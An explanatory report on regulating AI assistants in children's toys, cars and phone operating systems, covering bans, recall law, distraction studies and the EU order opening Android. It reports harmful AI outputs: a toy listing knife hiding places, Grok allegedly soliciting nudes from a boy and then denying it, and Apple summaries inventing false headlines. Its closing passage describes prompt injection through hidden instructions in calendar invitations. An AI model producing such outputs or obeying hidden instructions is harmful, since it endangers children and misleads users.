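A toy sold in the United States must meet more than 100 tests and safety standards, and an outside laboratory must do the testing. The ones Murray and colleagues describe apply to the physical toy. A children's toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead and no more than 0.1% of each of eight phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic. Toys for children aged 7 and under must not have exposed sharp edges or points. Other rules cover small parts, button batteries and warning labels.

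Kumma could have met every limit on lead, phthalates and sharp edges while giving the replies that PIRG recorded. The bear's conversation can also change overnight, unlike its lead content.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data about a child. Murray and colleagues could start talking to Kumma straight out of the box, without being asked for that consent. But the law does not cover what a toy tells a child.

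### Bans in two states, and a European rule for 2030

California's governor signed Senate Bill 867, a temporary ban on toys that include a "companion chatbot", on 10 September 2026, and the ban starts on 1 January 2027, Giella reports. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bars anyone from making or selling such a toy, holding one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

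SB 867 defines a toy as a product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. An earlier draft covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by under-18s, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show. Adding marketing to the definition makes it harder for a seller to advertise a plush bunny for three-year-olds and then argue that it isn't a toy because its age setting is 16.

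The law handles changes after sale less well. It bans making and selling toys that include a companion chatbot, but its text does not mention updates. Suppose a company sells a plain talking toy and adds a companion chatbot six months later through a server-side change. Read literally, the law leaves room to argue that the ban does not apply, because the toy did not include the chatbot when the company sold it. A court might reject that argument, especially if the company had planned the change from the start. Families may also keep the AI toys they have, and the makers may keep changing the models.

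An exception for voice-controlled speakers raises a similar difficulty. A stand-alone speaker is exempt only if its assistant does not sustain a relationship across interactions and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response. If a company gave the assistant long-term memory, the speaker could lose its exemption without any change to its hardware. If the speaker was designed for children's play, shops might then no longer be allowed to sell it.

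New York passed a similar law in November 2026. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under and runs for five years from 22 February 2027.

The European Union's new toy regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, applies from August 2030. Manufacturers will have to assess a toy's hazards before sale, including, where relevant, the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. Each toy will also need a digital product passport with information about its compliance. The reference to mental health gives European officials a clearer basis for examining a toy's conversations with children than American toy standards do. But Kumma shows that a single assessment before sale may reveal little about how a toy will behave a few weeks later.

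### The industry's reply

The Toy Association, the American trade group, told PIRG that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards, and advised parents to buy from reputable brands and shops. It was talking about toys in general. Its answer would be inadequate for AI toys, because the standards that Murray and colleagues describe do not test conversation.

Miko has answered more directly, telling Newsweek that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests, that it holds a children's privacy certification, and that PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safeguards. It is hard to judge the internal tests without seeing them. The point about PIRG is stronger, because PIRG is a critic of AI toys and also found Miko 3 relatively careful in 2025.

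The organised opposition to California's ban came from the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in March 2026 that the bill was too broad and would deny children useful technology (*California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, 2026). The technology may well have such benefits. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which practice with a chatbot improved results in primary-school English classes for foreign learners. They add that researchers want systems designed for specific lessons, but Murray and colleagues did not find such systems in the toys.

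The objection to breadth has some force, because from January California will treat a bear that ends inappropriate conversations the same way as a panda that lists hiding places for knives. Fairplay would accept that result, because it argues that even toys that give safe answers create false friendships and take time away from other people (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025)). A narrower rule could work for anyone worried mainly about dangerous answers. It could require a maker to repeat hour-long tests, including role-play, whenever it changes the model or the filters, and to keep the previous version running until the new one passes. FoloToy's week-long audit suggests that such testing need not take long. Enforcement would be harder, since an inspector would first have to know that the model had changed.

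## Chatbots in cars: Gemini in GM vehicles and Grok in Teslas

Carmakers were updating cars remotely long before toymakers put chatbots in teddy bears, and car regulators already have rules for such updates. But those rules mainly cover crashes and systems such as brakes and steering, so they are poorly suited to the chatbots that Tesla and General Motors (GM) began adding to their cars in 2025 and 2026.

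### Gemini: an offer to 4 million cars

On 28 April 2026 GM (2026) announced that Gemini would replace Google Assistant in Chevrolet, Buick, GMC and Cadillac vehicles from model year 2022 onwards. About 4 million vehicles on American roads, all with Google's software built into the dashboard, were eligible, though some owners may not have accepted Gemini.

Gemini is off by default in GM cars, and owners can decline it. The software arrives through a background update to the Google Assistant app, and a screen offers Gemini the next time the driver starts the car. GM TechLink's guide for dealers, *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, tells technicians not to accept on a customer's behalf. An owner who accepts can later return to Google Assistant through the settings menu, unlike a household that accepts Gemini for Home.

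Google releases the update to customers' accounts in stages, and GM TechLink warns dealers that the timing of the offer "is not determined by GM". Dealers may therefore be unable to tell customers when the assistant in their car will change.

Drivers can use Gemini to get directions, choose music, adjust the heating, hear and answer text messages, and ask about the vehicle's systems. Neither the announcement nor the dealer guide mentions steering, braking or acceleration. This suggests that Gemini has no access to them, but neither document lists what Gemini cannot control. A footnote restricts Gemini to people aged 18 and over, but children in the car can presumably talk to it too.

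The assistant changed again within six months. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) reports that in October Google began bringing Personal Intelligence to cars with its built-in software. The feature lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google services. *Carros da GM começam a receber IA do Google* (Cassita, 2026) reports that GM has also started a gradual release of Gemini in Brazil, and Periódico Zócalo's *GM integra la IA Gemini en sus autos en México* describes one in Mexico.

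GM also plans its own assistant for late 2026, to work alongside Gemini (Walford, 2026, *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*). In The Next Web's *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles*, a GM executive described taking an existing model, training it on vehicle specifications, shrinking it and running it on the car itself. Owners have some reason to ask what these assistants will do with their data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, took action against GM for selling drivers' location and driving data, allegedly without clear consent.

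### Grok: from answering questions to opening the glove box

Tesla gave owners less choice. From 12 July 2025, all new Teslas came with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, already installed, according to Fortune (2025). Many older Teslas received Grok through an over-the-air update. Just days before 12 July, a change to Grok's instructions had led it to post antisemitic messages on the social network X.

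Tesla's help page *Grok* explains how to open the chatbot from the screen or with a button on the steering wheel, but mentions no way to remove it. Drivers don't need an account to use Grok. Conversations go to xAI, and Tesla says they stay anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the car. That protects privacy, but it could make it harder for Tesla to investigate a complaint about what Grok said in a particular car.

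At launch, Grok could not control anything in the car. The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* and TechRadar's *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant* show how quickly its role grew.

| Date | What Grok could do |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Answer questions, with no control of vehicle functions |
| February 2026 (British release) | Set destinations, change routes, explain dashboard alerts |
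| Spring 2026 | Respond to a wake word and set reminders tied to a place |
| Summer 2026 | Make and answer calls, change the music and climate settings, open the glove box |

In April 2026 Tesla's help page still said that Grok did not issue commands to the car, although British drivers could already use it to set a destination. Tesla may not count navigation as a vehicle command. Either way, an owner whose car came with a chatbot that only answered questions could use it to control functions of the car by voice a year later.

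### The Toronto complaint

Tesla began installing Grok automatically in some Canadian cars in October 2025. That month Farah Nasser, a former journalist, was driving through Toronto with her son, who was 12, her daughter and her daughter's friend. Her son had switched Grok to a personality called "Gork", labelled "lazy male", and the children were asking it whether Ronaldo or Messi was the better footballer. According to Nasser, Grok then asked the boy to send nude pictures. She told the broadcaster CBC that the adult-content setting was off, but so was the children's mode (MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*).

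Nobody recorded that exchange, and CBC could not verify it. Nasser filmed a second conversation after parking in her garage. According to the Canadian news site Daily Hive, she told Grok that it had earlier asked her to send something, and asked what it was. Grok answered that it was probably a nude, made a crude sexual remark, and then denied having made the request to a child.

Nasser's question had not mentioned nudity, so the answer gives her account some support. But a personality designed to be crude might have given the same answer without any earlier conversation. The video better supports the claim that Gork made sexual remarks with the adult option off, assuming Nasser had not changed the settings. Only repeated tests, like those PIRG ran on toys, could show how often this happens.

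Tesla did not respond to CBC. CBC and Daily Hive each received the reply "Legacy media lies" from xAI, which appeared to be automatic. Grok's terms say it is not directed at children under 13 and that older teenagers need a parent's permission. Such terms do little in a family car, where Grok can respond to anyone's voice, as Digital Today notes.

Nasser said that a label such as "R-rated" in the menu would have stopped her son from choosing Gork (AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*). The Australian motoring site WhichCar lists children's stories and trivia alongside adult personalities called "Unhinged" and "Sexy" in the same menu, and says Tesla has not explained how it moderates them while someone is driving. Tesla could start every car in the children's mode and require an adult to turn it off.

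*Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, classifies the case as an incident. But an AI system wrote that classification, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry also rests on a single unverified account, which matters to anyone counting incidents in the monitor.

### Does talking to a chatbot distract the driver?

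The most relevant study is *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026). It tested Gemini Live, the version of Gemini for longer conversations, on public roads in Maryland in a Chevrolet connected to a phone. The researchers recruited 32 drivers, excluded six, and describe a final group of 24, balanced by age and sex.

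Each driver wore a device on the collarbone that vibrated every three to five seconds, and pressed a button on one finger whenever they felt it. Drivers miss more of these vibrations when another task takes more mental effort. Glasses recorded when drivers looked at the screen. Drivers followed a map throughout. For comparison, they also made hands-free phone calls and did a demanding test in which they checked sums while memorising words.

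| Task while driving | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following the map only | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds |
| Longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds |
| Sums and memory test | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds |

Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as a phone call, and clearly more than just following the map. Conversations did not become more demanding over the six minutes for which there was enough data. Glances away from the road averaged far less than the two-second limit in guidelines from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The guidelines also call for at least 85% of drivers to spend less than 12 seconds in total looking away from the road during a task. Single questions to Gemini met that standard, but longer conversations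 did not.

Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the safe use of such assistants. Their argument depends on earlier studies of everyday driving, which found that hands-free calls did not raise the risk of a crash, even though experiments consistently show that conversation slows reactions. Drivers probably compensate by slowing down, leaving more room or pausing the conversation. By this reasoning, if Gemini is about as demanding as a call, it should be about as safe.

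This is plausible, but the study did not measure crashes or how long people would talk to Gemini if left to choose. Those conversations could last longer than calls with a friend, who eventually hangs up, because a chatbot is available for the whole journey. The route avoided motorways and heavy traffic, all the drivers already used voice assistants several times a week, and the vibration test is poor at separating tasks of similar difficulty. Google also paid for the study, helped conceive it and took part in the decision to publish, and two of the five authors work there.

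A simulator study at Virginia Tech, *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), gave a more favourable result. Forty people, with an average age of 24, drove three times for about 15 minutes, once without an assistant, once with one that only played scripted lines, and once with one based on ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, they drifted less within the lane (0.21 on the study's measure, against 0.25 in each of the other two conditions) and sped up and braked more evenly.

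The drivers chose whether and when to talk, so they could stay quiet at difficult moments. This is realistic, but it means the study cannot show what happens when a child runs into the road while the driver is absorbed in conversation. A hidden operator also played sympathetic remarks after each staged hazard, so not every line was an ordinary ChatGPT reply. Steady steering also doesn't show that a driver would notice danger quickly.

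Voice control could either reduce distraction or add to it. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes a laboratory experiment in which talking, but not listening, slowed people's eye movements. But drivers in a University of Washington study weaved about 42% more when using a touchscreen, according to Frank (2026) in *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study*. Asking Grok to change the temperature may therefore be safer than searching for the setting on a screen, whereas debating football with it adds distraction without replacing another task.

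Good evidence is lacking on whether cars with these chatbots crash more often, which is the most important question. NHTSA planned guidelines for voice controls as the last of three stages of its work on driver distraction, but has never issued them. It has proposed a study of modern voice commands, and Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection* supports the study.

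### Advice and commands

A chatbot can also affect driving when the driver acts on its answers. In the Virginia Tech simulator, drivers asked ChatGPT for guidance about the road 19 times, including whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead and whether they should go around some people. ChatGPT ran on a tablet behind the driver's seat and had no view of the road. A driver who asks Grok about a dashboard alert could keep driving because of a wrong answer.

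When a chatbot carries out commands, part of this process no longer depends on the driver's judgement. Opening the glove box by mistake is harmless, but navigation errors can be more serious because a Tesla using its self-driving software follows the route in the navigation system. A misunderstood destination can therefore change where the car goes, even though Grok doesn't control the steering. Digital Today described a test drive in which Grok carried out some navigation commands incorrectly and gave different answers to the same question, though this is only one anecdote.

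Tesla has also put a version of Grok in its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Wilson (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* that the company has not said what this version can do for passengers. If it can change the destination, a passenger will have fewer ways to correct a mistake than a driver would.

### What NHTSA can treat as a defect

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. The agency can audit the certification later, as it began doing with the Cybercab in September 2026 (Condon, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*). Its main power over cars already on the road is the recall.

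Under the federal vehicle safety law, a defect can be in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials, and this includes software. The defect must also relate to safety, which in practice means it must create an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one.

A carmaker that finds such a defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the carmaker does not act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The same duties apply when the remedy is an over-the-air update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and checks to its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The cars downloaded the update, so most owners did not need to visit a garage, but Tesla still had to file a public notice describing the defect.

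A carmaker can improve its software at any time, but it must notify NHTSA if an update fixes a safety defect. The agency has objected when a company seemed to skip that notice. In September 2021, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect the lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA, which was already investigating crashes into such vehicles, wrote to ask why Tesla had not filed a recall.

NHTSA has also acted on features that had nothing to do with driving:

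- In December 2021 it opened an investigation into about 580,000 Teslas that let people play games on the front screen while the car was moving. Tesla agreed to lock the games during driving.
- In February 2022 Tesla recalled a similar number of cars because a feature called Boombox could play sounds outside the car and drown out the warning noise for pedestrians.
- In the same month it recalled about 27,000 cars because a software error could weaken windscreen defrosting.

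These cases suggest how NHTSA might treat a chatbot. A sexual remark to a child, as alleged in Toronto, creates no obvious risk of an accident, so it probably falls outside the agency's powers, however harmful it is. A chatbot that draws drivers into long conversations resembles the games on the front screen, but NHTSA would need evidence that it raises the risk of crashes. An assistant that turned off the defroster when asked for music would be easier for NHTSA to act on, because the fault would affect the driver's view.

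Bad advice is harder to classify. If a car's built-in assistant told drivers they could ignore a brake warning, NHTSA could argue that the car was performing dangerously. The carmaker could reply that the driver made the decision, or that the fault lay in a service running on another company's computers. NHTSA is not known to have ordered a recall over a chatbot's words, so nobody has tested either argument.

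### Which crashes companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve a driving system in use within 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without a human, and more limited systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. For cars with a supervising driver, a company has to report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. For driverless cars, the order also covers less serious crashes, including some that only damage property. By September 2026, NHTSA was investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly, according to Condon.

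Carmakers do not have to report a crash just because the driver was using a chatbot. Suppose a Chevrolet driver hits a cyclist while talking to Gemini. If the driver was steering unaided, the order does not apply. If GM's hands-free driving system, Super Cruise, was on, GM must report the crash, but only because of Super Cruise. The reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether chatbots cause crashes.

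NHTSA can also learn of faults in assistants from carmakers, which must send it copies of the bulletins they send to dealers about defects, including minor ones. That is presumably why its website has GM's *Google Assistant Voice Command Will Not Open Applications* (2026), a bulletin about a fault in Buicks and other vehicles. If Google had caused and fixed such a fault on its own servers before GM wrote to dealers, GM might not have written a bulletin.

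### How UN Regulation No. 156 handles updates

Many countries outside North America require government approval before a carmaker can sell a new type of car. This creates a problem when software can change an approved car overnight. UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, addresses it in several steps:

1. The carmaker sets up a documented process for preparing, checking and recording software updates. An approval authority or its technical service audits the process and issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years.
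2. Before releasing an update, the carmaker identifies which vehicles and systems it affects. It checks whether the update affects anything covered by the car's approval, such as braking or steering, or adds or changes functions.
3. If the approval is affected, the carmaker must ask the authority to extend it or grant a new one.
4. The carmaker gives the software relevant to each approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation concerned, so steering software, under Regulation No. 79, has an R79SWIN. The number changes when a software change requires an extended or new approval, and an inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port.
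5. For an over-the-air update, the carmaker must tell the user what will change. The car must have enough power to finish, and must return to the old version or a safe state if the update fails.

The European Union has required this for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. Japan also applies the regulation. The United States and Canada do not belong to the agreement behind it, so the regulation did not govern GM's American release of Gemini or the arrival of Grok in Toronto.

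Where the regulation applies, it would cover an update that installed Grok in a car. Tesla would have to record the update and check its effects on approved systems. A chatbot that only answers questions probably would not affect the approval for steering or brakes, so the identification numbers would stay the same. The check would not assess whether the chatbot is suitable for children.

A change of model on xAI's or Google's servers would probably not count as a software update under the regulation, which defines one as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version". A server-side change sends no such package to the car. The identification numbers would stay the same even if the new model were worse at understanding navigation commands, because the car would already have the software that carries out those commands.

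Changes to an assistant that runs on the car's own computer, like the one GM has planned, would be easier to track. Replacing its model would mean installing new software, so in a country that applies the regulation, the carmaker would have to record and assess the update. But if the assistant could also send difficult questions to a server, the carmaker's records would cover only the part in the car.

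## Assistants in phone and computer operating systems

A phone's operating system controls its microphone, its screen and what each app can access, so the company that makes the system can give an assistant powers that ordinary apps lack. Android apps run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that normally stops one app from controlling another or reading its data. A chatbot in a sandbox can discuss a message if the user pastes it in, while an assistant built into the system can read the message on the screen, find the flight it mentions in the user's email and send a reply.

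The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes things Google's Gemini can do on Android phones that rival assistants mostly cannot. Users can start it by voice while the screen is off. It can make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number when the user's partner texts to ask about it. It can order a meal by opening a delivery app in a hidden window and tapping through the menus.

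A built-in assistant's text also appears in the phone's own alerts and menus, where people may not realise AI wrote it. Apple's news summaries caused trouble for this reason.

### A headline the BBC never wrote

In late 2024 Apple gave recent iPhones a feature that condenses several notifications into one summary. The week it launched in Britain, some people received an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom American prosecutors accuse of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reported that the rest of the alert, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

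Apple's AI summaries contained other errors. In November a summary of New York Times alerts had apparently read "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported only a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Other alerts with the BBC's logo falsely said that Luke Littler had won a darts final he had not yet played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay (Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025)).

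The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised to make the AI's role clearer. Critics wanted more, because a label would not correct a false headline. On 16 January, about a month after the complaint, Apple announced that it would suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps (BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*).

Readers, the BBC and Apple each had only a partial view of the problem. Readers saw the false headline but had to open the notification to find the real one. The BBC knew what it had sent but not what each phone displayed. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that Apple's model ran on the phone itself. Apple therefore would not normally have seen the text either. Owners could report a bad summary, but Apple did not disclose how many did.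 TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* reports that the false alert about Mangione reached "an unknown number of people".

Responsibility was unusually clear, because Apple made the phone, the operating system, the feature and the model. But the error appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC had to ask Apple to stop it, because only Apple could turn the summaries off on every phone. Owners could turn them off on their own phones.

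Apple suspended notification summaries for news through the iOS 18.3 update, so phones that had not installed it presumably kept summarising the news. The update also put the remaining summaries in italics and let owners turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). With the same update, Apple began enabling the rest of Apple Intelligence automatically.

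The programmer Willison (2024) concluded that language models should not summarise headlines without human review. Such review would have been hard to arrange because each phone summarised a different set of private notifications. Letting publishers exclude their own alerts would have been simpler.

### Back with a warning

Apple restored the news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Owners could now accept or refuse summaries by category, and Apple labelled each news summary as written by Apple Intelligence (MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025)). Apple said it had improved the summaries, but heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described early results as ranging from funny to confusing.

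When Apple brought back AI summaries of news notifications in iOS 26 beta 4, it warned users on the set-up screen that a summary may change a headline's meaning and told them to check important information, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, had asked Apple not to bring the feature back until there was no risk of false headlines. The warning is honest, but having to check every summary against the original would defeat the purpose of summaries.

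AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model for bias, which is much harder to notice than a false headline. The non-profit ran made-up texts through the model using Apple's tools for app developers. In 200 news stories, the model's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for Black people and more than 80% for Hispanic or Asian people. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. A smaller Google model, Gemma3-1B, invented associations in 6% of cases.

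These figures come from texts designed to expose bias, so they don't show how often it occurs in real notifications. Apple has also introduced new models since. But the pattern would be almost impossible to spot from one phone, because a summary that mentions someone's ethnicity can be accurate. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of summaries to see it, and repeat the comparison every time Apple changes the model.

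### Switching off one feature at a time

Owners can turn off much of the AI in a phone or computer, but usually not all of it at once. On Windows, for example, someone who has removed the Copilot app and switched it off in Word, Excel and PowerPoint will still find it in Outlook, which has its own setting. People who sign in with a work or school account may not see the switch in Word. Turning off Recall stops it from saving new snapshots, but deleting the old ones is a separate step. Morgan reports that Which? members ask how to remove Copilot from Microsoft's office programs far more often than any other AI feature.

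Apple has offered one main switch for Apple Intelligence, but CNET found that the photo-editing tool Clean Up stayed after the switch was off. People who want to keep some features have to find the right settings. Apple lets iPad owners turn off notification summaries completely or for chosen apps. Messages and Mail have their own summary switches (Bushe, 2026, *Turn Off AI Summaries on iPhone*), so someone who turns off notification summaries can still get a machine-written preview of an email.

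Android is harder to describe because each manufacturer can adapt it. According to the European Commission, Android phones can also come with preinstalled language models that other companies' apps can use. Removing an assistant would not necessarily remove the model or stop other apps from using it.

Opting out of AI training is also different from turning off an AI feature, so someone who has opted out may still have the assistant on every screen. The American digital-rights group EFF notes that many AI tools collect data by default about how people use them (EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026)). It argues that people should always be able to opt out of having their data used for training.

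None of these systems seems to give owners a single list of the AI features that are running, with what each one can read and whether it uses a server. Such a list would help more than another switch, because people can't turn off a feature they don't know about.

### The 11 features Google must open

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android that its own services have. It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. The order covers 11 features, and Google may require an assistant to pass a certification before using five of them.

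| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button | No |
| Wake word | Respond to a spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
| Stored app data | Search data that apps and the user agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Make suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Live sensor data | Use the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
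| App actions | Send a message or create a note in another app | Yes |
| Screen automation | Tap through another app in a hidden window | Yes |
| System settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Other on-device models | Install and run its own models | No |
| Background running | Finish a task while the phone is idle | No |

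Google must provide this access free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones. When Google adds a new function to one of the features for its own assistant, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Users still have to consent before an assistant can use a feature.

The European Commission expects users to benefit from AI interoperability on Android starting in July 2027 (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google's formal deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has a further year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications on 1 May. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

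Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, arguing that the order would weaken privacy and create security risks (Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*).

### Security and competition

Two Google security managers, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), set out the company's objections most fully in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They object most strongly to the rule on live sensor data, because Google would have to open the microphone, camera and screen to any app without certification. They describe this as hidden, continuous access of the kind that makers of malicious software want. The Commission requires the same user consent and awareness as for Google's own services, so the access need not be hidden. But a person who agrees to let an assistant listen has no practical way to judge whether its maker can keep the recordings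 safe.

They also object that users can bypass certification for a particular assistant. A phone scammer could talk a victim through the steps. This is a serious weakness because the bypass exposes people who are easy to pressure, while the careful people certification protects would probably have avoided a suspicious assistant anyway. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) supports opening phones to rivals but wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards can withstand this kind of abuse.

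Other parts of Google's case are weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion in annual losses to scams, which shows that phones attract criminals but not how much the order would add to those losses. They also complain that outside bodies could certify assistants without Google's oversight. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the decision has Google approve those bodies and lets it revoke a certificate or temporarily suspend an assistant that threatens serious harm to users.

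That analysis raises the opposite concern, that Google has too much control over its competitors. The five features that may need certification are among the most valuable to a rival, and conditions such as being "adequately hardened" against AI risks are hard to check. Outsiders will also see less of how Google complies than under an earlier draft, which would have required publishable versions of all its progress reports. Google now has to supply a publishable version of only the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more.

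Supporters of opening Android argue that an assistant cannot compete with Gemini if it can't do the same things. Google replies that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. This shows that people can choose another chatbot, but not that it can read their calendar or order their dinner. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues for setting the rules in advance because ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, most people might have years of habits and personal data tied to one assistant.

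Competition could improve privacy too. Bologa points out that a rival assistant might collect less data or process more of it on the phone, but needs access to the same calendar and tools as Gemini to be useful. Her best proposal is to put Google's own assistant through the same tests as its rivals. The tests would include a malicious meeting invitation and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. If Gemini failed, Google could hardly argue that excluding rivals makes the phone safe.

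### No new Siri on European iPhones

Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, saying that launching Siri AI would oblige it to let any rival assistant read private data and control other apps without adequate protection. Apple Watch owners in the EU cannot use Siri AI either, because the watch needs an iPhone that has it. Mac and Vision Pro owners can use it, so the dispute concerns access for rivals rather than the safety of Siri AI.

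Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would reach the same functions as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused, perhaps because Siri AI would have had a long head start. Apple could fairly reply that Google got more than a year to open Android and can keep offering Gemini in the meantime.

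The two sides also disagree about who ignored security. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards (Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the rejected proposals.

In its response to the draft measures for Google, Apple warned that opening voice activation could lead to accidental recordings (Apple, 2026). Apple also has an interest in the Android case, so its support for Google is not neutral, but the risk is real. False activations already happen with a single assistant, and a phone listening for four wake words would be more likely to activate by mistake.

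*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman expected Siri AI to reach iPhones in Europe in about five more months at best. Until then, a family in Berlin can use it on a Mac but not on an iPhone. They avoid any faults it might have on the phone but also miss its benefits there. No regulator has found the assistant unsafe.

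### Would several assistants be safer than one?

If 40 million phones use the same assistant and its provider releases one seriously faulty update a year, all 40 million phones have the fault at once. If four equally careful providers had 10 million users each, there would be four faulty updates a year, each affecting 10 million phones. The yearly total of affected phones would be the same, but fewer would have a fault at the same time. An owner with a second assistant already installed could also switch to it while waiting for a repair.

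This benefit depends on the assistants running on different models. Apple Intelligence now runs on Google's Gemini (iPhone Life's *Apple Announces an LLM-Like Siri & Smarter Apple Intelligence*), so some faults could appear on both iPhones and Android phones. The Commission's order could lead more assistants to share a model, because it guarantees rivals equal access to Google's on-device models, and a small company might well use Gemini Nano instead of building its own. Four brands of assistant could then make the same mistake, though some brands' own instructions and filters might catch it.

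Having several assistants on one phone also gives attackers more ways in, because each assistant that can read email might follow instructions hidden in a message. Owners would be safer giving only one assistant access to email, even if they keep a second installed.

Responsibility would be harder to trace. Suppose someone with a nut allergy asks a rival assistant to order dinner "as usual", and it orders a dish with nuts. The assistant may have misunderstood the request or relied on a bad summary from Google's on-device model. Android's automation tool may have tapped the wrong item, or the restaurant may have changed its menu. The restaurant's records might show only an ordinary order, because the tool imitates a person using the app. If Gemini had placed the order, Google would have controlled everything except the restaurant's app and perhaps the phone.

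A log on the phone could settle many such cases if it recorded which assistant acted, which model version it used and what it tapped. The owner would need to be able to read the log and share it with investigators. Google could also use its certification terms to require providers to report each model swap and repeat the relevant tests, and apply the same rule to Gemini.

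## Instructions hidden in messages and calendar entries

An assistant that orders dinner or lists tomorrow's meetings has to read text that other people wrote, such as menus, emails and invitations. Anyone who writes such text can try to control the assistant by hiding an instruction in it, which is called prompt injection. Researchers have used this method on Google's Gemini to open a home's windows and start video calls. There is no public evidence of criminals doing the same to ordinary households. Abusive partners, however, already misuse shared accounts and devices without needing hidden instructions.

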